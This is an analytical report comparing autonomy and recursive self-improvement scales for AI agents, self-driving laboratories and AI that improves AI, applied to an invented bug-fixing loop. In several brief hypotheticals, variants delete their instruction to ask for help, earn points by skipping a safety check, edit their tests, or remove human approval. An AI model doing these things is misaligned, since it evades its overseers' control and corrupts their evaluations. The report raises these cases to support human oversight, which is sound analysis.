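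Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, handle the problem by giving each agent two ratings. Writing from within ExxonMobil, they compare agents to employees who can do a job alone but still need somebody's approval. One rating, from C1 to C5, covers what the agent can do. The other, from A1 to A5, covers what the company allows:

- At A1 the agent performs single tasks when a human calls on it.
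- At A2 it only gives advice.
- At A3 it acts under human supervision.
- At A4 humans set the goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps.
- At A5 humans set only the policies within which it operates.

An agent's capability level caps its autonomy level, so a C3 agent can get no more than A3. The company then uses a risk assessment to decide whether to allow less. This seems the most useful way to handle the dispute, because a company can record that it has deliberately restricted a strong agent. But the cap is only a rule for the company, and a careless team could still run a weak agent unsupervised. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid running the harmless calculator in the background, since a program that only returns results when called is C1.

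In an improvement loop, a variant can delete its own instruction to ask for help, so the agent could end up working at a higher level of autonomy than anyone on the team chose. Autonomy therefore remains a design choice in a loop only if the people who define the search space keep that instruction outside it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can verify a developer's choice of autonomy level. These are digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could consult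 the certificate when combining agents into larger systems. A system of only L1 agents, for instance, would get stuck because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success threshold, they would rate it L5. Otherwise they would repeat the test with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent succeeded. An agent designed to wait for permission would stall in the first run, so its design does affect its rating.

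The result also depends on the threshold. The starting agent in the invented loop repairs 40 of the 100 bugs. Evaluators would rate it L5 if they required 40 repairs, but lower if they required 60, because they would have to help it reach that number. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

Certificates would be awkward for self-improving agents because a change to the model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate them. Feng and colleagues suggest faster renewal for minor updates. But the invented loop changes its agent's prompts and tools on purpose, and each of the 200 variants it creates over twenty rounds would technically need its own certificate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises the related problem that an evaluation of a model doesn't transfer to versions that people modify and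 redistribute.

A more practical approach might be to certify the fixed parts of the loop, such as the search space, the tests and the team lead's veto, and then certify the one agent the team wants to install. The first certificate would describe a process, so it would need a different kind of evidence from the autonomy case for a single agent.

### Rating the invented loop

On Morris and colleagues' scale, the bug-fixing loop is probably Level 4, because the AI drives the work and the team lead only gives feedback. That rating leaves out who chose the 100 bugs and who installs the result.

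Feng and colleagues' scale puts the loop at L4 because the lead is an approver. As with the driving levels, her sixty approvals in a row don't change the rating, although Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at L4. The result of their test could still depend on what the loop does when evaluators ignore its requests. If it waited for a reply, it would fail without an approver. If the team had built it to continue after an hour without a reply, it would keep the same variants that she approved and could be rated L5. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring levels like these can carry similar risks. An agent that needs one easy approval before it can earn money is about as risky as an agent that needs none.

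The loop's rating on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale depends on which tasks count. If the tasks are writing, testing and keeping edits, the loop does all of them in normal conditions and the lead provides oversight, which suggests A.4. If they also include choosing the objective and deploying the result, the loop relies on the team for critical decisions and is nearer to A.3.

Their other scales fill some of the gap. Installing the agent would raise its efficacy even if its autonomy stayed the same, because it would move from a test environment to customers' code. The highest level of goal complexity includes agents that can generate their own goals. But these scales grade what an agent can affect or pursue, not who has the right to choose the objective or to deploy.

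The agent is at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' table from the first round because it creates and runs code. Removing the team lead would not change its level. Under their stricter definition, the fixed limits on what the agent may change would probably keep it below the top level.

Zheng and colleagues' permission levels come closest to describing the human functions in the loop. The loop is A3 with the lead's veto and A4 without it, because the team still sets the goal and the constraints. If the team set only a general policy and let the agent choose its goals, the loop would be A5. Theirs is the only one of these scales whose top levels distinguish humans who set goals from those who set only policies. It still doesn't separate the objective from the search space, since A4 covers both.

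### More than one user, more than one agent

All of these scales are easiest to apply when one agent does a task for one user. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticises Feng and colleagues for treating autonomy as an interface decision about specific tasks instead of as sustained, self-directed behaviour. Twenty rounds of self-editing are sustained, but the interface still matters because it determines whether the lead gets a chance to stop a round. The bigger difficulty for these scales is that a loop may have several users with different powers.

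In Feng and colleagues' example, the person who wants the report also answers the agent's questions and judges the result. At a company, a product manager might choose the 100 bugs and then leave the loop alone (L5, observer), while the team lead approves variants (L4, approver) and an engineer advises the loop when a test breaks (L3, consultant). The same loop would then have three levels at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow the principal to be a group of people, which produces a single rating but doesn't show how the group divides its authority.

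That division matters when the score is wrong. Suppose the lead notices that variants are gaining points by skipping a slow safety check. She can reject the ones she notices, but the same shortcut will earn points in the next round, because only the manager can change how the loop calculates the score.

The loop's output also differs from an ordinary task's because a poor variant that survives a round can pass its faults on to later agents. If an agent writes a poor economic report, the user can throw it away and the same agent can try again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* comes closer to describing such a loop, with a top autonomy level for systems that can acquire resources, create other agents or modify their own deployment. But a team could grant those powers separately. The invented agent, for example, can rewrite its own scaffold but can't obtain more computers or install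 itself for customers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a modified agent becomes a different agent, and suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. In a self-improvement loop, checking only the agents that reach customers would be too late, because a variant the team never installs may still write the one it installs.

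## What do the scales for self-driving laboratories and AI scientists add?

A self-driving laboratory resembles an improvement loop more than a self-driving car does, because it repeatedly chooses something to try, tests it and uses the result to choose again. Chemists and biologists have built such laboratories for decades, and several groups have adapted the driving levels to them. One of these scales grades who defines the search space, which the driving levels leave out and Zheng and colleagues' permission levels for agents merge with setting goals.

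### How a self-driving laboratory works

Suppose a chemist wants a catalyst that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. She picks five ingredients, sets a minimum and maximum amount for each, and decides to measure the hydrogen produced per hour. The laboratory then repeats a cycle:

1. Software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested mixture, the model predicts the hydrogen output and how far off that prediction might be.
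2. A rule uses these predictions to pick the next mixture.
3. The software turns the choice into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots prepare the mixture, shine light on it and measure the hydrogen.
5. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used method for step 2. It balances testing mixtures that should do well against testing mixtures whose results are uncertain. For example, the model might predict 60 units of hydrogen for one mixture, give or take 5, and 50 units for another, give or take 20. A simple version of the method adds the uncertainty to each prediction, giving 65 and 70, so the robots test the second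 mixture.

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found improved catalysts.

In the terms used for improvement loops, the chemist sets the objective and the search space, the software proposes candidates and the robots evaluate them. The hypothetical bug-fixing loop keeps three variants and drops seven, whereas the laboratory keeps every result, because results from bad mixtures also improve the model. Some laboratories aim to learn how a system responds in general rather than to find the best candidate. King cites a drug-combination screen with this aim, covering 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, which produced useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments.

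Laboratory papers use the phrase "experiment selection" for step 2. This step corresponds to proposing variants in an improvement loop, because the choice comes before the test.

### Levels based on closing the loop

Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted the driving levels to laboratories that engineer organisms. They treat the investigator as the driver and the equipment as the car:

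- **Level 0, no autonomy:** people do essentially all the work.
- **Level 1, investigator assistance:** machines such as pipetting robots do specific tasks, but people set up each one carefully.
- **Level 2, partial autonomy:** the system helps without being asked, for example by checking its operation against a list of likely problems or filling in the details of a plan.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the system designs, builds and tests over several cycles, and involves people only when something odd happens or a batch ends.
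- **Level 4, highly autonomous investigation:** the system carries out all the protocols and routine analysis, while people interpret the data in light of their goals and adjust the plans.
- **Level 5, machine investigator:** people set goals and receive results.

Level 3 is the major transition, because the system has to learn something from each cycle. If a piece of DNA fails in testing, the system must at least avoid proposing it again in the next design. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) adopts these levels and counts a laboratory as self-driving from Level 3 upwards.

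Closing the loop doesn't require modern AI. Tobias and Wahab describe a chemistry robot from 1988 that measured a reaction's yield and raised it by adjusting the reaction time or the amount of one ingredient. They judge that it meets the criteria for Level 3, where they also place most present-day self-driving laboratories. The level is therefore a poor measure of how hard the science is.

Other groups put the transition at a different number. In *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026), Level 3 means that scientists can operate the laboratory remotely through software but still direct the experiments themselves, and the loop closes only at Level 4. Readers therefore can't tell whether software chooses the experiments in a "Level 3" laboratory unless they know which scale the writer used. Fox and Martens also warn against treating the levels as a ranking, since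 a well-run Level 2 system may be more useful to a shared facility than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) defines levels from L0 to L5 based on five functions: carrying out the experiment, analysing data, interpreting data, making decisions, and passing information between steps. Each level requires a minimum of automation in every function, so the least automated function limits the overall rating. In one example, a project to find better ways of charging batteries, software did all the analysis, interpretation and decision-making, which would qualify for L3. But people still had to put the batteries in the testing machine, start and stop the tests, and decide when the experiment was complete, so the paper rates the project L2.

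This method identifies the bottleneck well but describes everything else poorly. An L2 rating normally suggests that people make the scientific decisions, but in the battery project they mostly connected steps that software had already planned. A function profile, which lists the five functions separately, would show this at a glance.

Hung and colleagues also surveyed 102 researchers and asked the experimentalists what they would not want to automate. About a quarter were comfortable with automating the full workflow. The others wanted to keep certain tasks for people, including generating hypotheses, defining objectives, designing experiments and interpreting data. Many of these researchers would apparently stop well short of the top level. The team recruited by email and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

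### Grading hardware and software separately

A laboratory can have clever software and no robots, or excellent robots that follow a fixed list of instructions. Tom and colleagues therefore proposed a scale in 2024 that grades the two separately. Tobias and Wahab reproduce it in their review. Its hardware levels run from manual experiments (0) through single automated tasks (1) and automated workflows (2) to a laboratory where people only restock, reset and maintain the equipment (3). The software levels are:

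| Software level | Who sets the search space | Who picks the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0, human ideation | Human | Human |
| 1, single cycle | Human | Computer, for one cycle |
| 2, closed loop | Human | Computer, for many cycles |
| 3, generative | Computer | Computer |

In the catalyst example, software at level 2 could try any mixture of the chemist's five ingredients. At level 3 it could also decide that a sixth ingredient was worth trying.

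A grid combines the two ratings into an overall level from 0 to 5. Level 4 requires at least 2 on both scales, and Level 5 requires 3 on both. A laboratory whose software sets its own search space can get no higher than Level 4 if its robots are only at level 2. It would then have the same overall level as a laboratory where people set the search space, so the separate ratings are more informative than the overall level.

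Software can set the search space without setting the objective. Tobias and Wahab describe a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that designs new molecules, makes them, measures them and uses the data to design better ones. They compare its autonomy to that of RoboRXN, an IBM system they place at software level 3. The MIT platform generates its own candidates, but it optimises three particular properties, including the wavelength of light the molecule absorbs most strongly. It could work through a huge range of molecules without assessing whether those were the right properties to improve. The grid does not separately rate who chose the properties.

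Tobias and Wahab consider software autonomy more important for science, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a human worker couldn't do. That is reasonable where ideas are concerned, but a robot that runs hundreds of experiments a week makes some searches practical that a person working by hand would never finish, so the hardware rating is worth keeping for laboratories.

### Who may let a laboratory run itself?

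Most of these scales assume that the people using a laboratory also own it. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, wrote a scale for large shared facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists may get only 48 to 96 hours with an instrument and can't spend much of that time training software.

At Level 0 of this scale, a person does everything. At Level 1, a script runs fixed commands and carries on even if the sample has fallen apart. At Level 2, the system reacts to simple measurements, for instance to focus an instrument. At Level 3, it recognises scientifically interesting features and aims the instrument at them, within an operational design domain. If the data fall outside what its model can handle, it returns control to a human. At Level 4, it plans work across many samples, and a human can veto its plans. At Level 5, it forms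 hypotheses, tests them and updates its theories without human intervention.

Le Houx argues that Level 5, the top of the scale, poses an unacceptable risk at a shared facility, where experiments vary widely and a mistake can be very expensive. The scale is a useful precedent for AI companies because it shows that a group can define a level precisely in order to rule it out.

Le Houx also cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, as a demonstration of Level 5. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab at Level 4 and say that nobody has achieved Level 5. People gave A-Lab a list of target compounds. It then proposed up to five recipes for each, carried them out, and used the results to look for better ones. Le Houx emphasises that this cycle ran without supervision. For Tobias and Wahab, a Level 5 system would need only high-level research goals. Tobias and Wahab's rating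 seems more accurate, because a list of specific compounds settles much of what the research will be about.

### How long can the laboratory run alone?

A buyer or regulator can't tell from an autonomy level how often someone has to enter the lab. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) recommends reporting six measurements alongside the degree of autonomy: operational lifetime, throughput, precision, material usage, the range of conditions the equipment can reach, and how efficiently the system finds good results.

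They classify a system's operational lifetime as unassisted if it runs with no human help, or assisted if it gets help such as refilling a bottle. Either kind of lifetime is demonstrated if somebody actually ran the system that long, and theoretical otherwise.

Their own laboratory, for example, used a tiny droplet reactor to build up coatings on particles one layer at a time. One ingredient spoiled within two days, so the system's demonstrated unassisted lifetime was two days. With someone preparing a fresh batch every two days, its demonstrated assisted lifetime was up to one month, without stopping or cleaning. They also report two figures for throughput. The equipment could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but it took about 100 with the slower reactions they were studying.

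These figures are easy to check and hard to inflate, unlike most autonomy levels. But unattended running time doesn't measure autonomy. One of Le Houx's Level 1 scripts could run all night with nobody present and collect useless data from a ruined sample. A long unassisted lifetime is impressive only if the system can also detect when something has gone wrong.

Precision matters for a similar reason. When Volk and Abolhasani added random error to the measurements in simulations, the software made slower progress towards the best conditions. They recommend repeating one experiment many times to see how much the results vary, with a random experiment before each repeat so that the repeats resemble normal operation. They also suggest comparing the software's choices with random ones. A laboratory that tests thousands of mixtures might find a good one through sheer volume, even if its software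 chooses no better than chance.

### From a fixed question to choosing the problem

The scales so far mostly describe laboratories that search for a better material or molecule. King, whose team built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, uses "AI scientist" for a more general system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its beliefs. Adam did this for the functions of yeast genes, and Eve searched for new drugs. King's levels cover both kinds of system:

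| Level | What the system does | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no scientific autonomy | Calculates or searches on request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1, task | Performs one limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide inputs and interpret the result |
| 2, workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
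| 3, closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, available actions and boundaries |
| 4, research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5, open-ended | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

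At Level 3, the catalyst laboratory looks for the mixture of five ingredients that produces the most hydrogen. The chemist knows in advance what question the laboratory will answer, though the answer may be a surprise.

At Level 4, the chemist would ask for a practical way to make hydrogen from sunlight. The system might find that its best catalysts stop working after an hour and decide to investigate why. This subsidiary question adds a measure of success, because the system now has to track how long a catalyst lasts as well as how much hydrogen it makes. It also changes the search space, since the answer may depend on temperature or impurities that the original experiment held constant. The chemist still controls the overall goal and the budget, but the system now helps set the measure of success and the search space, which she previously set alone.

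Her remaining control depends heavily on the review points, but King's definition doesn't set their frequency. A system that reports to her every evening and one that reports once a year could both be Level 4, although the second could work for many months on a question she would have quickly rejected.

At Level 5, the system might conclude that storing hydrogen is a more important problem than making it, and invent a new kind of measurement to study storage. It would need a way to judge importance, which is much harder to score than hydrogen produced per hour. King thinks humans are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely answerable. He adds that higher autonomy will require systems that can recognise when an instrument is inadequate and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

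According to King, current systems usually work in domains that humans chose, and their instruments, objectives and permitted actions are largely set in advance. By his definitions, most of them are therefore at Level 3 or below.

Between Level 3 and Level 5, the system takes over both choosing the question and creating the experimental space, but these changes can happen separately. The MIT platform generates new molecules to test, but people chose the properties it should improve. King's table has no obvious place for it, because the question is predefined, as at Level 3, while the software creates much of the experimental space. Conversely, a system might choose which disease to study but have to pick from a fixed list of approved drugs.

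*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates chemistry agents by the outermost feedback loop they can reliably complete without mandatory human intervention. An L1 agent assists people or follows a fixed workflow. An L2 agent revises its plans using computed results, and an L3 agent does so using physical experiments. An L4 agent sets its own scientific agenda. The word "mandatory" usefully distinguishes a person who may step in from one whose approval the system must wait for. But L4, like King's Level 5, makes choosing the agenda the last step to automate, although a careless team could hand over that choice much earlier, to an agent that is bad at running experiments.

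### Applying the laboratory scales to an improvement loop

The bug-fixing loop is Level 3 on King's scale because the team fixes the objective and the permitted changes in advance. It would reach Level 4 if the team asked only for a more useful coding agent, and the loop found that most failures came from large programs, wrote new tests for them and worked on those. At Level 5, it might prioritize preventing bugs over fixing them.

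Tom and colleagues' grid gives a more precise result, placing the loop at Level 4 overall if the test program counts as a fully automated laboratory. The loop then gets the top score of 3 for hardware, and a 2 for software because the agent proposes changes over many cycles but the team sets the search space. Any similar loop that runs on computers would also get a 3 for hardware, so it could move up the scale only by letting the computer set the search space. For a chemistry laboratory, that is one of several criteria that affect the level.

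It would still need finer divisions, since "human" and "computer" are not the only possible answers. The team might let the agent propose new tools but require approval before it used them, or let it edit everything except the tests. These scales show that people can grade the search space, but whether it should define a level is a separate question.

Laboratory software can enforce the limits that researchers set for an AI agent. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose the order of measurements in a chemistry experiment, interpreted the results, flagged failed sample transfers and found the best-performing chemical. Before the experiment began, researchers set its limits and approved it. The laboratory's software checked every request, so the agent could neither change those limits nor control the instrument directly. A team running an improvement loop could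 use the same arrangement to keep its agent from editing the tests.

The running-time measures apply to the invented loop with little change. If the loop waits for the team lead after every round, its demonstrated unassisted lifetime is one round, or 1,000 test runs, and its demonstrated assisted lifetime is twenty rounds. Those two numbers describe her involvement better than the word "supervised". The 100 bugs also become less useful as a test with repeated use, so the team could report how many rounds the loop can run before it needs new ones, as Volk and Abolhasani reported how long their ingredient lasted.

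The advice about precision also applies to coding agents, because an agent may fix different bugs each time it runs. If the starting agent fixes 40 bugs in one run and 44 in another, a variant that fixes 43 hasn't shown improvement.

The biggest difference from AI systems that improve AI is that a self-driving laboratory doesn't usually redesign itself. Unlike a better coding agent, which writes the next edits, a better catalyst has no part in choosing the next experiment. The laboratory's model improves as data come in, but people normally fix the method for updating it and the rule for choosing experiments. Laboratory levels therefore describe little of what happens when the system under test is also doing the research.

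Some exceptions come closer to an improvement loop than the catalyst laboratory does. *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware-Software Harness* (2026) describes an optics system that helps develop the software it uses to operate its equipment. That software determines which commands the system can carry out and what it can measure, so the system can widen its own search space. Improving an instrument interface is still far from building a better researcher, however. *Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI* (2025) proposes a top level for laboratories that keep learning and evolve by themselves.

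The physical work in a laboratory has no close counterpart in software. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) lists misaligned robots among the disruptions laboratories have to expect, and Fox and Martens mention clogs, unwanted solids and contamination, which experienced technicians deal with routinely. Servers fail too, but a team can usually restart a crashed test from a saved copy, which is impossible with a contaminated sample.

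Physical experiments also limit how long a system can take to respond. Le Houx gives the example of a crack growing by one micrometre per second. Following it in steps of a tenth of a micrometre leaves a tenth of a second per step, and Le Houx wants the system to react ten times faster than that, within 10 milliseconds. A system that responds too slowly to steer the experiment drops from Level 3 to Level 1, even though the same software might be Level 3 for a slower crack. In the invented loop, the 100 bugs don't change while the agent works, so a slow agent only takes longer and costs more money.

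## Which scales have been written for AI that builds or improves AI?

Unlike the laboratory scales, scales for AI development have to cover a process that can change the thing they grade. Some measure how much work or authority people have handed over, as the driving levels do. Others leave out the human role and measure how deep the changes go, from a better answer on one task to a new way of making improvements. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both usually end with a machine that improves itself.

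### Automating a data scientist's job

*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker et al., 2021) sorts tools for automated machine learning (AutoML) into seven tiers by how much of a data scientist's work they do. This early scale predates coding agents.

To help a bank keep its customers, someone must first turn that goal into a question that data can answer, such as which customers will close their accounts next month. They then decide what counts as an example, work out which facts about each customer might help, train several models, compare them on fresh data and explain the results to the bank. At the lowest tier, people program all of this by hand. As the tiers rise, software takes over training the models, then comparing alternatives and preparing the data. Software formulates the question only near the top of the scale, and in 2021 people still mostly did that themselves. At the highest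 tier, software handles the whole sequence, so a bank manager could use it without a data scientist.

The tiers measure only labour, not who could veto the chosen model or who decides whether the bank will use it. The process also isn't recursive, since a model that predicts which customers will leave doesn't build a better AutoML tool. But the order of the tiers has lasted, and most later scales also put choosing the question at or near the top.

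### Five levels of recursive self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues (2026), has five levels written specifically for recursive self-improvement. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), its 35 authors include researchers affiliated with ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* adds that part of their motive is the rising cost of developing advanced models. The levels are:

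- **Level 1:** the AI carries out upgrades that humans designed.
- **Level 2:** it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- **Level 3:** it also decides what to learn next, and so what experience it needs.
- **Level 4:** it also controls how it adapts after deployment, turning feedback from real use into lasting changes.
- **Level 5:** it can redesign the improvement process itself, and its successors go on using the new process.

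A system moves up a level when it gains control over one more kind of decision. At Level 1 an engineer tells the bug-fixing agent to add a search tool, and the agent writes the code. At Level 2 it reads the logs of its failures and concludes for itself that it needs one, as in the invented loop. At Level 3 it might notice that it fails on large programs and collect bugs from them to practise on. At Level 4 it would learn from the bugs customers bring it and keep what it learned. At Level 5 it might decide that keeping the three best variants is wasteful and write a different rule, which later agents would use.

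A team could easily hand these decisions over in another order. The invented agent is in most respects an ordinary Level 2 system. It doesn't choose its own practice bugs, as at Level 3, or learn from customers, as at Level 4. But it already edits the prompts and tools it uses to write the next round of edits, so it changes part of the improvement process, as at Level 5.

Real experiments can also fall on the boundary between two levels. *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The one it chose used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early model's alignment scores close to those of the released version. Choosing the approach is a Level 2 decision, but choosing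 the examples that a model learns from looks more like Level 3. The two levels are hard to separate whenever the fix for a weakness is new training data. Because one model was improving another, it is also unclear which one should be rated.

#### The 491 papers

Duan and colleagues also classified 491 papers on their ladder. They put 75.4% (about 370 papers) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5, which leaves about 92 at Levels 3 and 4.

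They assigned these levels themselves, and some boundaries, such as the one between Levels 2 and 3, are soft enough that another group might have split the papers somewhat differently. The concentration at the lowest levels is large enough that it would probably remain. The percentages cover only published research, so they aren't an estimate of how far automation has gone inside AI companies, which don't publish everything they run. Each paper also counts equally, whether it describes a small demonstration or a large training system.

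Sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem, according to The Rundown AI, so the 5.9% figure does not mean that the 29 papers at Level 5 describe 29 systems that keep getting better at improving themselves. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Duan and colleagues separate structural recursion from effective recursion. An agent that replaces the rule for keeping variants and leaves the new rule to its successors has changed the structure of the loop even if the new rule is worse, so it takes a measurement to show that the change was effective.

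For that reason, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends separately recording which changes a system can now accept, how efficiently it proposes changes, and how good its successors are.

#### What humans may keep at Level 5

Even at Level 5, Duan and colleagues allow people to set the objectives, prevent the system from altering its evaluations, grant or withdraw access to resources, and veto releases. Anthropic's narrower definition of recursive self-improvement would exclude a system with all of these controls.

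By 爱范儿's account, a Level 5 system can change how later rounds evaluate results. This is compatible with the power to protect evaluations if there are two sets of tests. The bug-fixing agent could write new practice bugs and change how the loop scores them, while the team kept 50 other bugs that the agent never saw and ran the finished agent on those. If the team had only the first set, it would be judging the agent on tests that the agent could change.

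爱范儿 also describes a more radical end state in which the AI proposes its own goals too, but the ladder has no separate level for it. Level 5 includes both systems that redesign their improvement process for a goal their owners set and systems that pick their own goal, a distinction most people would want to know about.

AI companies' safety frameworks use different measures. Google DeepMind's, for example, sets a threshold at fully automating the work of a Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The five levels don't account for cost or speed, so an expensive system that took a year over each improvement could still be rated Level 5 but would fall short of that threshold.

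### Permission to revise a running system

Companies call databases, clouds and operating systems "AI-native" without agreeing on what the label means. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, proposes to define it by who may change a system rather than by how clever its AI is.

The definition depends on separating occupancy from revision authority. Whatever makes a decision occupies it, and whoever may change how the decision is made has revision authority over it. Tan's running example is a cache, a small, fast store of data that has to discard something when it is full. A neural network might choose what to discard thousands of times a second. But if engineers installed the network and only they can retrain or replace it, it occupies the decision as what Tan calls "an expensive resident" and has no revision authority.

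This resembles the difference between labour and authority, except that a person can have authority over every individual decision without having any over the rule behind them. For example, the team lead can veto each variant, but she can't change the rule of keeping three unless the team also gives her that right.

Tan sorts a system's decisions into levels, each of which determines the options at the level below it. For the cache they look like this:

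- **L0, purpose:** what the system is for, and what counts as correct.
- **L1, design:** what the main components are, how they connect and what must never go wrong.
- **L2, implementation:** the code that does the work inside that design.
- **L3, policy:** the settings that the code offers, such as whether to throw out the item that has gone unused for longest.
- **L4, runtime:** throwing out this particular item now.

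Tan's three grades correspond to L1, L2 and L3, the levels at which an AI can hold authority. L0 stays with humans, and an L4 decision can't be revised because it is over as soon as it happens. Lower numbers mean more authority, the reverse of nearly every other scale.

| Grade | What the AI may revise | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| S3, self-tuning | Settings within the existing code | A log of each change in conditions, the new setting and the outcome |
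| S2, self-rewriting | The code, behind fixed interfaces | The code change, the record of the checks it passed, what triggered it and the fallback |
| S1, self-architecting | The design, under a purpose that humans own | The new design and new checks, with an argument that they preserve what must never go wrong |

An S3 system characteristically fails by continuing to tune when no setting works well, which may happen if customers start using the database very differently. It continues because deciding whether the code still offers the right kind of setting is one level above its authority. Tan therefore requires an S2 system to have an escalation detector, which detects that tuning has stopped working and triggers a rewrite. Without one, the system is only "weak-S2", meaning the AI can write new code but a human or a schedule has to trigger the rewrite. Tan thinks automating this trigger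 provides most of the practical value but is also the harder part, because to detect its own inadequacy, a system has to evaluate the procedures it uses to evaluate everything else.

An S2 system must also put every rewrite through a verification procedure and keep a verified fallback that uses no AI. If the new code misbehaves, the system switches back, so its worst case should be no worse than the fallback's. Tan adds that the switch must be reversible and must not leave corrupted data behind.

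To count as AI-native, a system needs the full S2 grade, including the detector, the verification and the fallback. The AI must also control which kind of decision-maker handles each decision, and humans must own the purpose, the objective and the rules about what must never go wrong.

#### Certificates for each change

Feng and colleagues' certificates cover one configuration of an agent, whereas Tan's certificate for S2 covers a single change. Each rewrite comes with its own evidence, which an engineer can examine in an ordinary code review. Tan's approach is much better suited to a system that keeps changing. It also makes a grade harder to fake, since a company that claimed S2 would have to produce the rewrites and their records.

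Someone still has to review the certificates, which could pile up as fast as the team lead's approval requests did. S1 has a more basic problem, because the old checks may no longer fit once an AI redesigns the system. The AI then has to redesign the checks too, and someone has to check the new ones. Tan concludes that an S1 system can make only redesigns that a human can understand well enough to audit, and calls the grade aspirational.

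#### Applying the grades to an improvement loop

Tan wrote the scale for systems software, such as caches and schedulers. When an agent rewrites a cache, the cache improves but the agent stays the same, so the process is recursive only if the system being rewritten is the AI itself. The bug-fixing loop would rate roughly weak-S2 on this scale, because the agent rewrites its own code within limits the team set, but the team decides when to start the loop. The loop would be closer to full S2 if a monitor started a new search whenever the installed agent began to fix fewer of its customers' bugs. Tan rates recent work in which AI discovers better algorithms, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as weak-S2 because people start those searches.

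The requirement for a fallback without AI is hard to apply to agents that fix bugs. A cache can always return to a simple rule that engineers have trusted for decades, but no such rule exists for fixing bugs. The team could fall back only on an older agent or a human programmer, and neither has guaranteed worst-case performance.

The definition is also inconsistent about performance targets. Tan lists targets, such as finishing 999 of every 1,000 requests within two milliseconds, among the design decisions at L1, but says elsewhere that choosing the target belongs to L0. A system at S1, the top grade, may revise L1 but not L0, so it is unclear whether the AI can change how it is scored.

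The other problem is that Tan's definition of an AI-native system, read literally, allows the AI to remove humans from the approval step. Tan counts having an agent tune the system while humans approve its changes as a choice about who decides, and the AI in an AI-native system controls exactly those choices at L2 and below. Tan surely doesn't intend to allow the removal, and a team could prevent it by listing human approval among the rules that the AI can't change, but the definition doesn't require this.

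Tan compares the grades to the driving levels and points out that a self-driving car on the road follows a fixed program. The company revises that program in a loop around the cars, collecting records of failures, retraining the software, testing it in simulation and sending out an update. So a robotaxi at Level 4 on SAE's scale would have no grade of its own on Tan's scale, though the fleet's maintenance loop would. Anyone grading AI that improves AI can likewise rate either an agent or the loop that keeps changing it.

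### Who sets the objective at the top?

In Tan's scale, humans set the objective at every grade. Duan and colleagues let people keep setting it if they want to. The *ZGCM-1* language model team distinguishes its two highest levels by who sets the objective.

Its rubric describes AI's part in the team's own research and development. At L1, humans direct and carry out the work while AI helps with individual steps. By L3, the AI manages routine workflows but needs human approval for consequential decisions. At L4, it plans, executes and iterates by itself within objectives and constraints that humans set. At L5, it also identifies research objectives and coordinates sustained improvement across the stages of the work without routine human direction. The team included L5 as a reference point and did not claim that any system had reached it.

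Nine core contributors each used the rubric to rate 11 categories of task. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5. The levels the team assigned to the categories ranged from L2 to L4, so the team prefers to give a level for each task rather than one for the whole workflow. The ratings are decent evidence that a single level would have hidden differences between tasks even within this project, but they are weak evidence about AI research in general because they come from nine people judging their own project.

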